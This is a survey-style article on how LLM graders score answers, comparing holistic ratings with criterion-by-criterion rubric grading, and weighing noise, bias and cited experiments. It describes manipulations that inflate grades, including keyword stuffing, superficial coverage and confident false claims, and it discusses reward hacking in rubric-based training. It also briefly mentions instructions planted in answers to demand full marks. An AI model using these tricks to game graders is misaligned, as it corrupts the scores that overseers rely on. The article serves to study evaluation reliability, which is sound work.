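# Rubric-guided and holistic LLM grading of manipulated responses

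## How the two kinds of grader score a response

In LLM grading, a large language model (LLM) judges a piece of text, most often an answer by another language model. The grader reads the question, the answer and some instructions, and returns a score, a yes or no, or a choice between two answers. Many papers call the grader a judge or a verifier. A holistic grader gives one overall judgement of the answer. A rubric-guided grader uses a rubric, which is a list of written criteria for a good answer. It usually decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a formula then adds up the verdicts. Padding an answer with the right terms or stating something false confidently can mislead either kind of grader, though not necessarily to the same degree.

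Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write LLM grading as E ← P(x ⊕ C). Here x is the material to evaluate, C is the context around it (typically a prompt template), P is the language model, and E is the evaluation the model generates from x and C combined. The grade is generated text, like any other output of a language model, so changing the wording of C can change the grade. If the model samples its output at random, the grade can also change when C stays the same.

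Researchers turned to LLM graders because open-ended questions have no answer key and human raters are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) compared GPT-4's preferences with people's on chat questions and found that they agreed more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agree with each other. Benchmarks have relied on such graders ever since. HealthBench, for instance, scores models on 5,000 medical conversations using criteria that physicians wrote.

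The same scores are now also used to train models. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes several answers to a question, the grader scores them, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, sampled 16 answers per question. In mathematics or coding, a program can check the result against a known solution. Rubric-based training uses an LLM grader instead, so *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the grader's reliability as a first-order concern. A grading error in a benchmark gives a model the wrong rank, but in training the error is repeated thousands of times, each time rewarding whatever caused it.

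### The formats

The simplest format is a score without a rubric. In the version Gunjal and colleagues used as a baseline, the grader receives only the question and the answer and rates overall quality from 1 (very poor) to 10 (excellent). The training code then rescales the rating to between 0 and 1. The prompt contains nothing about accuracy, completeness or length, so the grader determines how much a false claim lowers the score. Some versions add a reference answer so the grader can check facts against it, but they still don't include a list of requirements.

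A rubric-free grader can also choose between two answers. Zheng and colleagues gave the grader a question and two answers and asked which was better, allowing ties. Comparing answers directly can reveal small differences that separate scores would miss, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of answers. Graders also tend to favour one position, often the first, so Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only when the same answer won both times.

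A rubric-free grader can still receive detailed guidance. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), rubric-free graders rated two medical answers from 1 to 7 on completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety, then gave each an overall score. They were instructed to count specific false claims and to rank a short accurate answer above a long one with several errors. The format is rubric-free in the sense that no criterion refers to the particular question. But these instructions prime a grader to look for falsehoods, so it would probably catch more of them than a grader simply asked for a score from 1 to 10. Results from one rubric-free grader may therefore not apply to another.

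A grader given a rubric can still return a single score. Gunjal and colleagues gave a grader the full list of criteria, told it to "Consider all rubrics holistically", and asked for one rating from 1 to 10. They call this implicit aggregation, because the grader itself weighs the criteria against each other, and contrast it with explicit aggregation, where a formula does so. *Judging the Judges* (October 2026), a training study, still uses this format, with two graders that each read the whole rubric and give one rating from 1 to 5. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, points out a drawback of the format, which is that nobody can see what each criterion contributed to the score.

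Criterion-by-criterion grading makes those contributions visible. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) call its two versions batched and independent in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. A batched grader reads the whole rubric and returns a verdict on every criterion in one call, while an independent grader uses a separate call for each criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues used batched grading, and their grader wrote a short explanation and then "true" or "false" for each criterion. If a criterion has several parts, their instructions require the response to meet all of them, but only one item from a list introduced by "such as" or "for example".

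One argument for grading each criterion in a separate call comes from research on human raters, who tend to rate a response's other qualities higher when one quality impresses them (the halo effect). *Autorubric*, an open-source grading framework, makes one call per criterion by default for this reason (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026). *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) instead batches the criteria so that the grader sees the complete answer for each judgement, though a separate call can include the complete answer too. The more obvious advantage of batching is that it takes fewer calls. Gunjal and colleagues' medical rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, so grading 16 answers to one question would take about 120 separate calls but only 16 batched ones.

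The accuracy lost to batching seems to depend on the task. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports small and mixed changes for research reports but a much larger loss for coding tasks. When Mahmoud and colleagues regraded medical answers one criterion at a time, agreement with human experts changed by less than 1.5 percentage points. Batched and one-at-a-time grading also both rely on the grader applying the criteria it is given.

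These studies use "holistic" in different senses. Mahmoud and colleagues use it for grading without a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues use it for one overall score with the rubric in view, and *Autorubric*, by Rao and Callison-Burch, likewise defines a holistic rubric as a single score over several criteria. Within a year of that paper, the same two authors use the word in the opposite sense in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), where "whole-rubric (holistic)" describes a batched call that returns a verdict on every criterion. The narrower meaning is more useful for comparing the studies. In that sense, a holistic grade is one overall score or preference, with no verdicts on separate criteria. A single score given with the rubric in view is then both holistic and rubric-guided, while a batched call is not holistic.

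### The scoring formula

Each criterion carries a weight. A positive weight marks something the answer should contain or do, and a negative weight marks a fault. The grader reports only whether each criterion holds, so for a negative criterion the good verdict is "not met". This is easy to get backwards, and Mahmoud and colleagues spend several of the examples in their grading prompt on it. Their formula for the final score is:

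score = (weights of positive criteria met + absolute weights of negative criteria avoided) ÷ (sum of the absolute weights of all criteria)

In symbols, let w_k be the weight of criterion k, and let g_k be 1 if the grader marks it as met and 0 if not. Then

R = [ Σ(w_k > 0) w_k·g_k + Σ(w_k < 0) |w_k|·(1 − g_k) ] ÷ Σ |w_k|

R always lies between 0 and 1. Every weight in Mahmoud and colleagues' training data was positive, so the second sum has no terms and R is a weighted average of the verdicts.

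Other works treat faults as deductions. For rubrics that contain positive criteria, *Autorubric* subtracts the weights of the faults it finds, divides by the positive weights alone, and raises any negative score to zero. Zhang and colleagues also divide by the positive weights alone, as does HealthBench. *An Inspectable LLM Council* gives an example with graded verdicts in which the positive criteria earn 50 of a possible 60 units and one fault deducts 30, so the score is (50 − 30) ÷ 60, or 33.3%. It keeps negative totals.

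For any one question, both formulas put the answers in the same order, unless a cut-off at zero turns several bad answers into ties. Let P be the total positive weight, N the total absolute negative weight, and S the signed sum of the weights of all criteria marked as met. The deduction formula gives S ÷ P, and the formula above gives (S + N) ÷ (P + N), so both rise with S. But the two formulas can give very different scores. Mahmoud and colleagues scored the same untrained model on HealthBench both ways and got 0.212 with deductions and 0.474 with credit for avoided faults.

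Adding N gives credit for avoided faults, so the score is the same whether a rubric writer phrases a requirement as a fault ("contains a false statement", −5) or as a virtue ("contains no false statement", +5). If faults are deducted instead, the phrasing changes the denominator. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of expert-written rubrics for law and finance, proposes a normalised score partly to reduce this sensitivity. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) assumes non-negative weights, on the grounds that any negative criterion can be reworded as a positive one.

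### A worked example

Take the question "Why does the Earth have seasons?" and the following rubric.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| States that the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons | +5 |
| Explains that the tilt changes both the angle of the sunlight and the length of the day | +5 |
| States that the northern and southern hemispheres have opposite seasons | +3 |
| States that the Earth's changing distance from the Sun is not the cause | +2 |
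| Contains a false statement | −5 |

The absolute weights sum to 20. An honest answer might be: "The tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons. The hemisphere that leans toward the Sun gets steeper sunlight and longer days, so it has summer while the other has winter. Distance from the Sun is not the cause." This answer meets the four positive criteria (15 points) and avoids the fault (5 points), so it scores 20/20.

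An empty answer scores 5/20 because it meets no positive criterion but gets 5 points for containing no false statement. Any answer without a false statement therefore scores at least 0.25, and an answer can score zero only if it contains a false statement and meets no positive criterion. On a 1-to-10 holistic scale, an empty answer would presumably get a 1, which rescales to 0. Rubric and holistic scores of 0.25 are therefore not equivalent, so a fair comparison of the two formats has to compare how far a manipulation moves each score, or whether it changes the ranking.

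Now suppose the answer is a string of terms: "Axial tilt, 23.4 degrees, sun angle, day length, solstice, equinox." This is keyword insertion, which means adding terms relevant to the criteria without the content they stand for. The terms more often appear inside or after a real answer, but the bare string shows the effect most clearly. Because the string makes no claim about causes, a strict grader marks every positive criterion as unmet and gives 5/20, the same as for a blank page. A lenient grader who accepts a mention credits the tilt and sunlight criteria and gives 15/20. Adding "opposite hemispheres" and "not distance" would raise the lenient score to 20/20.

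The same model can be a strict or lenient grader, depending on its decision rule. Zhang and colleagues ran the same graders with conservative, neutral and permissive rules and measured how often a verdict stayed the same under all three.

Superficial coverage is harder to spot because the answer consists of real sentences on the right subject. The answer partly addresses a criterion, implies it, or only mentions its topic, without meeting it. An answer about the seasons might read, "Seasons happen because the Earth's axis is tilted. The Sun stands higher in the sky at some times of the year than at others. Australians celebrate Christmas in the heat, and many people wonder about the Earth's distance from the Sun."

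The answer meets the tilt criterion. Its sentence about the Sun's height meets half of the second criterion but omits the length of the day. The mention of Christmas in Australia hints at opposite seasons, but the answer never states that they are opposite. It also mentions distance without ruling it out as a cause. A strict grader gives 10/20, with 5 points for the tilt and 5 for the absence of falsehoods. A grader that fills the gaps from its own knowledge gives 20/20. Each gap corresponds to a type of false credit (a criterion marked as met when it is not) that Mahmoud and colleagues found in training runs: compound criteria met only in part, implied content treated as stated, and matches on topic alone.

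Confident wrong content consists of false statements made fluently and without hedging. An example is the honest answer with its last sentence extended to "Distance from the Sun is not the cause; in fact the Earth is closest to the Sun in July." The Earth is actually closest in early January. The response still meets all four positive criteria but now also meets the negative one, so it scores 15/20. A grader that lacks the correct date, or does not check it, gives 20/20.

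A perfectly accurate grader can also give an inflated score. If the rubric omits the five-point negative criterion, the total weight is 15, and the answer meets all the remaining criteria and scores 15/15. Mahmoud and colleagues call this a rubric-design limitation and distinguish it from verifier failure, which produced the 20/20. A better grader can fix only verifier failure.

| Answer | Every criterion applied strictly | Lenient grader | Strict, with faults as deductions |
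|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 20/20 | 20/20 | 15/15 |
| Empty | 5/20 | 5/20 | 0/15 |
| Keyword string | 5/20 | 15/20 | 0/15 |
| Superficial coverage | 10/20 | 20/20 | 5/15 |
| Complete, with one false claim | 15/20 | 20/20 if it misses the claim | 10/15 |

No such table exists for a holistic grader. It may see at once that the keyword string is not an answer to anything, a judgement for which the rubric has no line. It may equally let the date in July pass, since nothing in the prompt sends it looking for errors. And if it does notice the error, nothing fixes the penalty at a quarter of the marks. Only a test on the same answers can settle which way these differences fall. (An instruction planted in the answer and addressed to the grader, such as an order to award full marks, is a different attack and lies outside this comparison.)

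### Noise and susceptibility

Graders can go wrong in two quite different ways. Noise is variation in a grade that does not come from the answer: the same grader returns another score on a second run, or two graders differ over the same text. Susceptibility is the distance by which a manipulation raises a grade above what the answer deserves. Roughly,

observed grade = deserved grade + effect of the manipulation + noise

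The average of many independent runs shrinks the last term, and leaves the middle one where it was.

Zheng and colleagues warned in 2023 that "high consistency may not imply high accuracy". Suppose two graders each judge five times whether the keyword string meets the tilt criterion, which it does not. Grader A says yes every time, while grader B says yes twice and no three times. Zhang and colleagues measure repeatability as the rate of agreement over the ten possible pairs of five calls. Grader A gets 100%, even though all five of its verdicts are wrong. Grader B gets only 40%, because one pair of yeses and three pairs of noes agree, but just two of its verdicts are wrong. A majority vote over the five calls would correct B's errors but not A's. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* makes the same point about repeated votes: once they have averaged out the noise,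 more of them cannot correct an error that the grader makes consistently.

Evidence that written criteria make grades steadier shows that they reduce noise, but it leaves open whether they make grades harder to inflate. A criterion that limits the grader to one question, such as "does the answer mention the tilt?", might make grades both steadier and easier to inflate by adding a keyword.

Taking a vote among different graders may not solve the problem, because the graders may share blind spots. Rao and Callison-Burch compared LLM graders with Jev, a classifier-like model that returns probabilities over the permitted answers and writes no explanation, on essays, chat replies and other texts that people had already rated. When Jev was confidently wrong, 96.0% of the LLM graders' verdicts repeated its mistake, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. None of the texts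 had been manipulated, so the result shows only that graders of quite different design share errors, not that they fall for the same tricks.

Shared errors also make susceptibility harder to measure, because someone has to decide what score a manipulated answer deserves. Human experts cost too much for the tens of thousands of verdicts in a training run, so Mahmoud and colleagues used a reference panel of three stronger models from different companies. They counted a credit as false only when all three models rejected it. On a separate set of medical answers, the panel's unanimous verdicts matched expert pass/fail labels with a macro-F1 of 80.5 out of 100, a score that weighs passes and fails equally. That is in the range of agreement between human graders, but the panel can still be wrong. If it wrongly accepts the same answer as the training grader, the false credit is not counted.

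## How much noise criteria remove

The usual argument for splitting a grade into criteria is that several easy judgements should be steadier than one hard one. *SESSE* (2026), which proposes a way to derive criteria from a grader's own mistakes, argues that a holistic verdict combines every aspect of quality into one output, so two graders can disagree without anyone knowing why. Separate criteria confine the disagreement to particular questions that a person can inspect. This usefully makes disagreement easier to find, but whether it also makes disagreement smaller depends on how correlated the errors on different criteria are.

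### The arithmetic of averaging

Suppose a grader judges an answer on K equally weighted criteria, and write its verdict on criterion k as

g_k = d_k + b_k + e_k

Here d_k is the deserved verdict on criterion k, b_k is the grader's bias (its average error on that criterion over many runs), and e_k is the remaining random error, which averages zero. Let each e_k have variance v, and let the random errors on any two criteria have correlation r.

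The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs. There are K variances of size v and K(K − 1) ordered pairs with covariance rv. Dividing the sum by K divides its variance by K², so

variance of the average = [Kv + K(K − 1)rv] ÷ K² = (v/K)(1 + (K − 1)r)

With ten criteria and independent errors (r = 0), the variance falls to 0.10 of a single verdict's variance, v. With r = 0.5 it falls only to 0.55, about the same reduction as 1.8 independent verdicts would give. Adding more criteria barely helps, since a hundred would still leave 0.505, and the variance can never fall below rv.

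Unequal weights remove a little less noise than equal ones. If u_k is each criterion's share of the total weight, the variance becomes v[r + (1 − r)Σu_k²]. The five criteria about the seasons in the worked example have weights of 5, 5, 3, 2 and 5, so Σu_k² is 0.22, compared with 0.20 for equal weights. These five criteria average out independent errors about as well as four and a half equally weighted criteria would.

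The size of r depends on the kind of noise. If the grader judges each criterion in a separate call, sampling noise is independent across calls, so r is zero for that noise. In a batched call, an early verdict can influence later ones. For differences between graders, r may be high even with separate calls, because a strict grader tends to be strict about everything. Graders would also raise r if they based their verdicts on a general impression of the answer.

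Averaging over criteria or repeated runs doesn't remove the bias, because the average of the b_k stays in the final score whatever K and r are. If an answer meets none of its criteria and the grader wrongly marks each one as met 30% of the time, the expected score is 0.30 when it should be 0. With ten independent verdicts, the score has a standard deviation of 0.14. A longer rubric with a hundred independent verdicts makes the score more repeatable, with a standard deviation of 0.05, but the expected score is still 0.30.

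### How noisy a single score is

The formula compares an average with a single yes/no verdict. A holistic grade isn't such a verdict, so we need to know how noisy the holistic grade was.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge*, measured this by repeating the same grading prompts. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o each answered 29 questions in ten categories. Two small graders, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, scored every answer fifty times on a scale from 1 to 10, at the default temperature of 1.0 (temperature controls how randomly a model samples its output). They also chose between the two answers to each question fifty times.

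Differences between questions accounted for 55.3% of the total variance in the scores. The other 44.7% was variance within questions, which Yagubyan treats as noise. The standard deviation within a question was about 0.60 points, so a single score has a 95% margin of error of about ±1.2 points. The average difference between the two answers to a question was only 0.19 points for one grader and 0.36 for the other.

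The 44.7% is high partly because the answers vary little in quality. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of good answers, and both sets average above 9 out of 10. If the quality of the answers had a standard deviation of 2 points, the same 0.60 points of noise would make up only about 8% of the variance. The pooled share is also higher than either grader's own error share, which is about 42% for GPT-4o-mini and 23% for GPT-4.1-mini, based on the study's reliability coefficients. Perhaps the pooled figure also includes consistent differences between the two graders, or between the two answers to a question.

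Yagubyan measured the noise in single ratings but did not test a criterion-by-criterion grader, so the study does not show how much of that noise criteria would remove. A rough comparison is still possible. The single rating's standard deviation of 0.60 on a scale from 1 to 10 becomes 0.067 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a checklist has ten equally weighted criteria, each judged in a separate call, and each verdict departs from the grader's usual one 10% of the time, the checklist score has a larger standard deviation, 0.095. That 10% rate would have to fall to just below 5% for the checklist to be as steady as the single rating.

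This happens because a yes/no verdict that changes moves between 0 and 1, while a rating usually moves by about a point. The comparison is a bit unfair to checklists, because a checklist may also spread good and bad answers further apart, and ratings clustered above 9 have little room to vary. Still, ten criteria are not guaranteed to be steadier than one rating.

Averaging ten holistic scores also cuts their sampling variance to a tenth. It needs no rubric and costs about as much as making ten separate criterion calls. On Yagubyan's figures, the standard deviation would drop from 0.60 points to 0.19. Sampling noise is therefore a reason to use criteria only if they reduce it more than this averaging does.

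When the graders chose between the two answers, an average of 13.6% of their choices went against their own majority choice. Setting the temperature to zero, another way to remove noise, worked only in part. It reduced the rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remainder to small irregularities in how the provider runs the model. The order of the two answers also varied randomly between trials, so a preference for one position may explain some of it.

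Repeating the same prompt with the same grader cannot average out differences between graders or between prompt wordings. The two graders' majority choices agreed on only 22 of the 29 questions. On a subset of ten questions, a reworded prompt with the same meaning changed the majority choice in 5 of 20 cases. Written criteria might reduce both kinds of variation by specifying what the grader should look for. This seems a more promising argument for rubrics than the one about sampling noise, but it needs a direct test.

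### Splitting the answer or splitting the reference

*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) comes closest to a controlled test of accuracy. This single-author paper is separate from the work of Zhang, Li and colleagues on batched and independent grading. The grader received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to label the candidate as supported, partially supported or unsupported by the reference. A correct but incomplete answer counted as partially supported.

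Zhang compared four prompts of similar detail, each using a single call:

- The candidate-side prompt asks the grader to break the candidate into separate claims and check each against the reference.
- The holistic prompt gives a short general rubric (correctness, completeness, unsupported detail, and not being swayed by style) and tells the grader not to break the answer up.
- The reference-side prompt asks the grader to break the reference into claims and check whether the candidate covers each one.
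- The bidirectional prompt asks for both breakdowns.

The direction matters because a grader that checks the candidate's claims against the reference can miss omissions. Suppose the reference states that the Earth's tilt causes the seasons and that the two hemispheres have opposite seasons, and the candidate gives only the first point. The grader finds that the reference backs the candidate's one claim and may well call the answer supported. If it worked through the reference's claims instead, it would see that one is missing. A rubric of things an answer should contain works like the reference-side prompt, because it is also a list drawn up independently of the answer.

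Zhang built the labels from three existing question sets, with 200 questions and 400 candidates from each. In all three, the supported candidate was an exact copy of the reference. ASQA's questions have several correct readings, and QAMPARI's have lists of answers. For both sets, the other candidate contained half of the reference's answers. For TruthfulQA, it was a wrong answer, typically a common misconception. The table gives the percentage of labels that each grader got right.

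| Question set | Grader | Candidate-side | Holistic | Reference-side | Bidirectional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Opus 4.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 90.0 |
| ASQA | GPT-4.1 | 56.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 80.3 |
| ASQA | Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0 | 69.8 | 86.8 | 75.5 |
| QAMPARI | Opus 4.6 | 97.5 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 98.3 |
| QAMPARI | GPT-4.1 | 92.8 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 98.8 |
| QAMPARI | Gemini Flash Lite | 95.3 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.3 |
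| TruthfulQA | Opus 4.6 | 97.5 | 97.0 | 98.5 | 98.0 |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 96.8 | 97.3 | 98.0 |
| TruthfulQA | Gemini Flash Lite | 96.3 | 93.0 | 95.5 | 96.8 |

On ASQA, grading was worse when the prompt split the candidate than with the holistic prompt, and much better when it split the reference. Nearly all of the difference comes from the incomplete answers. Given the same texts each time, GPT-4.1 detected 16% of these answers with the candidate-side prompt, about 47% with the holistic prompt and 87% with the reference-side prompt.

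Both kinds of splitting used more tokens (the units of text that a provider charges for) on the two sets that test completeness. On ASQA, the reference-side prompt used 28–29% more than the holistic prompt, which seems worthwhile for a gain of 12 to 21 points of accuracy. On QAMPARI, it used 63–69% more and gained almost no accuracy, because the holistic prompt was already above 99%. The bidirectional prompt, which asks for both kinds of splitting, used over 70% more tokens than the holistic prompt on ASQA and was less accurate than the reference-side prompt.

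On TruthfulQA, the candidate-side prompt, which splits the candidate response into claims, was at least as accurate as the holistic prompt for every grader, including Sonnet 4.6, which Zhang ran with only those two prompts. The advantage was statistically significant for Gemini Flash Lite and Sonnet 4.6, at about 3 points each. Zhang hypothesises that checking claim by claim may help a grader notice contradictions while giving it no list of omissions.

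Zhang tested whether the candidate-side prompt did badly on ASQA just because it never mentioned completeness. With a version that did mention it, Opus 4.6 still got 78% right on a sample of 50 candidates, compared with 88–94% for three wordings of the holistic prompt. Capping the output length at different levels did not change the order either.

In another check, Zhang gave graders the holistic rubric but had them fill in the candidate-side output fields, which are lists of claims. Opus 4.6 got 40 of the 50 labels right, compared with 44 for the ordinary holistic prompt and 39 for the candidate-side one. GPT-4.1 got 31, compared with 36 and 29. Most of the holistic advantage disappeared when only the output form changed. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the form a grader has to fill in can matter more than the instruction to split.

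The order of the fields may also matter. In all four designs, the output starts with the verdict, followed by the lists of claims. Because a language model generates text in order, it produces a label before listing any claims, unless it reasons before starting on the form. Decomposition might help more if the grader had to list the claims first. Field order cannot fully explain the results, however, since the reference-side prompt has the same order and did very well.

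### The standard behind the label

The reference-side result has an obvious weakness. Incomplete ASQA candidates are built to lack half of the reference's answers, and the reference-side prompt tells the grader to look for exactly that omission. Zhang acknowledges this and labelled 60 candidates by hand to test the result under another standard.

The hand labels matched the constructed ones on 51 of the 60. The other nine were all incomplete ASQA answers, of which the sample had ten, and Zhang labelled all nine as supported. One correctly gave 6 December 1865 as the date the states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment but left out the amendment's passage, which the reference also covered.

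| Grader | Candidate-side | Holistic | Reference-side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 54 | 52 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54 | 53 | 51 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55 | 53 | 52 |

These are the numbers of correct labels out of 60, according to Zhang's reading, and their order is the reverse of that on ASQA. The candidate-side and holistic prompts differ by only one or two answers, and the labels come from a single annotator who may have seen the graders' outputs, so I would not conclude that splitting the candidate is better.

 

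In this subset, nine labels are enough to reverse the ranking, so a grader's accuracy means little unless we know whether the label rewards correctness or coverage.

An earlier version of the paper, *Rethinking Atomic Decomposition for LLM Judges*, reported that human annotations confirmed its ranking under both standards. Anyone who cites that version to show that holistic grading is generally better is relying on a claim that the current version no longer supports.

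Zhang also tested model-written answers and shortened some to make incomplete versions. All three graders agreed with the labels more often with the holistic prompt than with the candidate-side prompt. The largest gap was 113 to 76 out of 200. With the reference-side prompt, the graders marked most of the full answers incomplete. But the labels are too poor to support firm conclusions, because a model's full answer may not cover everything in the reference, and 25 of the 100 "shortened" answers were the full text with an extra full stop.

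### Tests against human scores

Human scores avoid the problem of constructed labels. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five grading methods with expert scores on four benchmarks. Three of the methods are relevant to splitting. The "single rubric" method puts the whole rubric in one prompt and asks for one score, so it is both holistic and rubric-guided. The "list of items" method judges each required item in a separate call and adds up the yes/no verdicts. "Criteria decomposition" uses the model o4-mini to turn a descriptive rubric into a hierarchy of weighted criteria, with weights tuned on synthetic answers.

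The table shows the average error as a percentage of the scoring scale, first for the single rubric and then for the split version. The split version is criteria decomposition for PERSUADE (school essays) and HarmBench (responses to harmful requests), and the list of items for BioTAQ (biology questions) and TwistDNA (logs of models trying to order DNA).

| Grader | PERSUADE | HarmBench | BioTAQ | TwistDNA |
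|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6 → 18.0 | 13.3 → 38.7 | 26.3 → 15.5 | 6.0 → 8.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4 → 13.6 | 9.8 → 23.5 | 12.0 → 14.4 | 3.8 → 8.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8 → 14.2 | 11.4 → 21.8 | 15.2 → 13.6 | 4.1 → 8.6 |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 → 15.5 | 10.5 → 19.6 | 13.1 → 14.6 | 4.5 → 7.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.9 → 16.7 | 14.6 → 25.1 | 17.5 → 14.8 | 10.5 → 13.1 |

Splitting increased the error in 17 of the 20 comparisons. The three exceptions are all on BioTAQ and involve the smaller graders. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku's improvement is large, and the others could be chance because the benchmark has just 48 answers. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models struggle to handle many requirements at once, which fits the pattern. BioTAQ is also the benchmark where experts marked answers against lists of up to 22 items, so the split grader used much the same method as the experts there.

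Dev and colleagues state that the single-rubric method cut the error by 9 to 25 percentage points, which is the report's best-known figure. They compared it with weaker baseline graders that also used the single-rubric method: an older open model called Prometheus on HarmBench and GPT-4.1 nano on TwistDNA. The figure therefore measures the benefit of a better model, not the effect of splitting.

The losses in the table also have causes other than splitting. Criteria decomposition replaces the original rubric with one that another model wrote, and its weights come from synthetic answers that may not resemble the real ones. PERSUADE's experts gave holistic scores, which may favour a grader that does the same. HarmBench's human score depends on whether a response carried out the harmful request, and there is no obvious reason for a weighted sum of nine subcriteria to track that. The list-of-items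 results on TwistDNA are harder to attribute to causes other than splitting, though the benchmark has only 70 logs. Each method ran once at temperature zero, so the results measure accuracy but not repeatability.

Essay scoring seems a natural place to compare the formats because teachers have long used both. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) tested five open models against human scores. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 0.60 on overall scores, compared with 0.41 and 0.32 on two sets of scores for separate traits such as grammar and organisation.

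Splitting the grade into traits may not have caused this gap, because the two kinds of score come from different datasets. The overall scores come from ASAP 2.0, which has essays by American pupils, and the trait scores come from ELLIPSE and DREsS, which have essays by learners of English. The human raters and scales also differ. No essay in the study received both kinds of grade, so the format could account for all of the gap or none of it.

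The comparison of short and long prompts is sounder, because it uses the same essays. The short prompt gave only the names of the traits and the scale, and the long one added the full rubric text. For Llama 3.1 70B, the full text raised agreement on the overall scores from 0.53 to 0.60. It lowered agreement from 0.32 to 0.24 on ELLIPSE, where the model had six traits to score, and from 0.41 to 0.39 on DREsS. For the other four models, agreement also rose on the overall scores and fell on DREsS, but on ELLIPSE it fell for only one, rose slightly for two and stayed the same for one. More detailed criteria can evidently raise agreement on a single overall score and still lower it when a model has several traits to score, though not for every model.

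The essay results also show the bias term in the formula. Every model scored essays lower than the human raters did on every dataset, with both prompts. Even with its better prompt, Llama 3.1 70B scored ELLIPSE essays 0.66 points too low on a scale from 1 to 5. Averaging can't correct this, because the mean of six trait scores that are all too low is also too low. Kucia and colleagues propose measuring the offset on a small set of human-scored essays and subtracting it, which is a sensible remedy for a steady bias.

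### What survives a matched prompt

The strongest result in favour of criteria is in *Thomson* (2026), a company's report on training models. Its grader derives criteria from an expert's model answer to each legal question, then scores precision and recall (roughly, how much of the answer is right and how much of the model answer it covers). These scores correlated much better with those of four legal experts than a simple rating did. However, the simple rating used a naive prompt, so the gain could come from the extra guidance as much as from splitting the grade into criteria. The developers were also evaluating their own method. Still, the result fits Zhang's on ASQA, where a list drawn from the reference beat a holistic prompt of similar detail.

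Elsewhere the gains are small or depend on the case. In the preference tests of *PReMISE*, DeepSeek-V3's direct verdicts were 67.8% accurate without a rubric and 68.6% with the best rubric. This 0.8-point gain is probably overstated because the best rubric was picked. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues generated checklists by six methods and tested them with models of eight sizes. Checklists tended to help in comparisons between two answers when the grader used them selectively.

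Splitting a rubric into separate criteria improves accuracy when the right grade is a count of required items, especially if the grader might otherwise overlook an omission. A holistic prompt with the same rubric has usually done as well or better, at lower cost, when the right grade is an overall impression. Much of the advantage of criteria over a bare request for a score may come from telling the grader what to look for.

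The evidence that criteria make grading more consistent is weaker than people's confidence in the claim suggests. None of these studies ran both formats repeatedly on the same answers. The closest test is Zhang's, which added a sentence of filler to each of 50 ASQA candidates. The candidate-side grader changed its label on one candidate with Opus 4.6 and three with GPT-4.1, while the holistic grader changed its label on two and five. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is only three labels in 100 across the two models.

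## Whether graders apply the criterion they are given

Adding up verdicts on separate criteria assumes that each verdict is about its own criterion. A grader might instead form one impression of the answer and repeat it for every criterion, or guess from a criterion's wording without checking the answer. Readers can't tell either of these from careful grading by looking at the final score.

### Reversing the criterion

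One way to test a grader is to reverse the meaning of a criterion and leave the answer unchanged. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,000 HealthBench conversations, using responses from Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Mistral-7B wrote the reversed criteria, and the researchers inspected the pairs by hand to check that the meaning had changed. The grader was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. If it applied the criteria, its verdict should have changed every time.

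| Verdicts on the original and the reversed criterion | Gemma responses | Llama responses |
|---|---|---|
| One "met", one "not met" | 168 (16.8%) | 322 (32.2%) |
| "Not met" both times | 824 (82.4%) | 646 (64.7%) |
| "Met" both times | 8 (0.8%) | 31 (3.1%) |

The verdict changed in only 16.8% of the pairs with Gemma's responses and 32.2% of those with Llama's. When it didn't change, the grader nearly always answered "not met" under both wordings.

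Even the changed verdicts are weak evidence that the grader noticed the reversal. For Gemma's responses, the grader marked the criterion as met in 13.3% of cases under one wording and 5.1% under the other. If the two verdicts were unrelated, those rates would make them differ in 17.0% of pairs, almost exactly the observed figure. For Llama's responses, unrelated verdicts would differ in 32.7% of pairs, compared with the observed 32.2%. The totals show no sensitivity to the reversal, though pooling so many different criteria could hide some.

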